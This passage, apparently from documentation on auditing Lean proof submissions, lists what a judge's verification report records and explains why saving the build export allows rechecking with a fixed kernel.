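| The submission and the hash of its export | 175,187 modules; hash begins `5ea74b91` |
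| Who reviewed the reference | Experts in Lean and number theory, for Mathlib's definition |
| The versions of Lean and its libraries, and how the judge verified the library files | Lean and Mathlib 4.33.1; byte comparison with the official cache |
| The theorems checked and the axioms they use | Five theorems; the three standard axioms |
| How the judge isolated the build | A second build in a sandbox gave the same export |
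| Each checker's exact version, options and input | For example, con-leche at commit `cd2eceab`, on the full export |
| Each result, with declined, timed-out and unfinished runs listed separately | Two bundled kernels declined; three kernel checks still running |
| The running time and hardware | For example, 27 min 42 s on 80 threads for nanoda |
| The time of the report, the configuration file and the commands | 20 November 2026, 22:05 UTC |

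For a routine benchmark problem, the report from `lake comparator --json` includes some of this, and the judge can add the hashes and versions automatically. The whole list is worthwhile for a famous theorem.

The judge should also publish the export itself if it isn't too large. Sutherland's export compresses to 7.7 GB. Anyone who has that file, the reference's export and the configuration can run `lake comparator` directly on the two exports, without compiling 17 million lines. This requires Lean 4.36.0, about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space.

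A saved export also helps when someone finds another kernel bug. A Comparator pass from early July 2026 that used only the official kernel doesn't rule out the phantom-parameter trick. If the judge kept the export, a fixed kernel can check whether the proof is still accepted, without a rebuild of the project.
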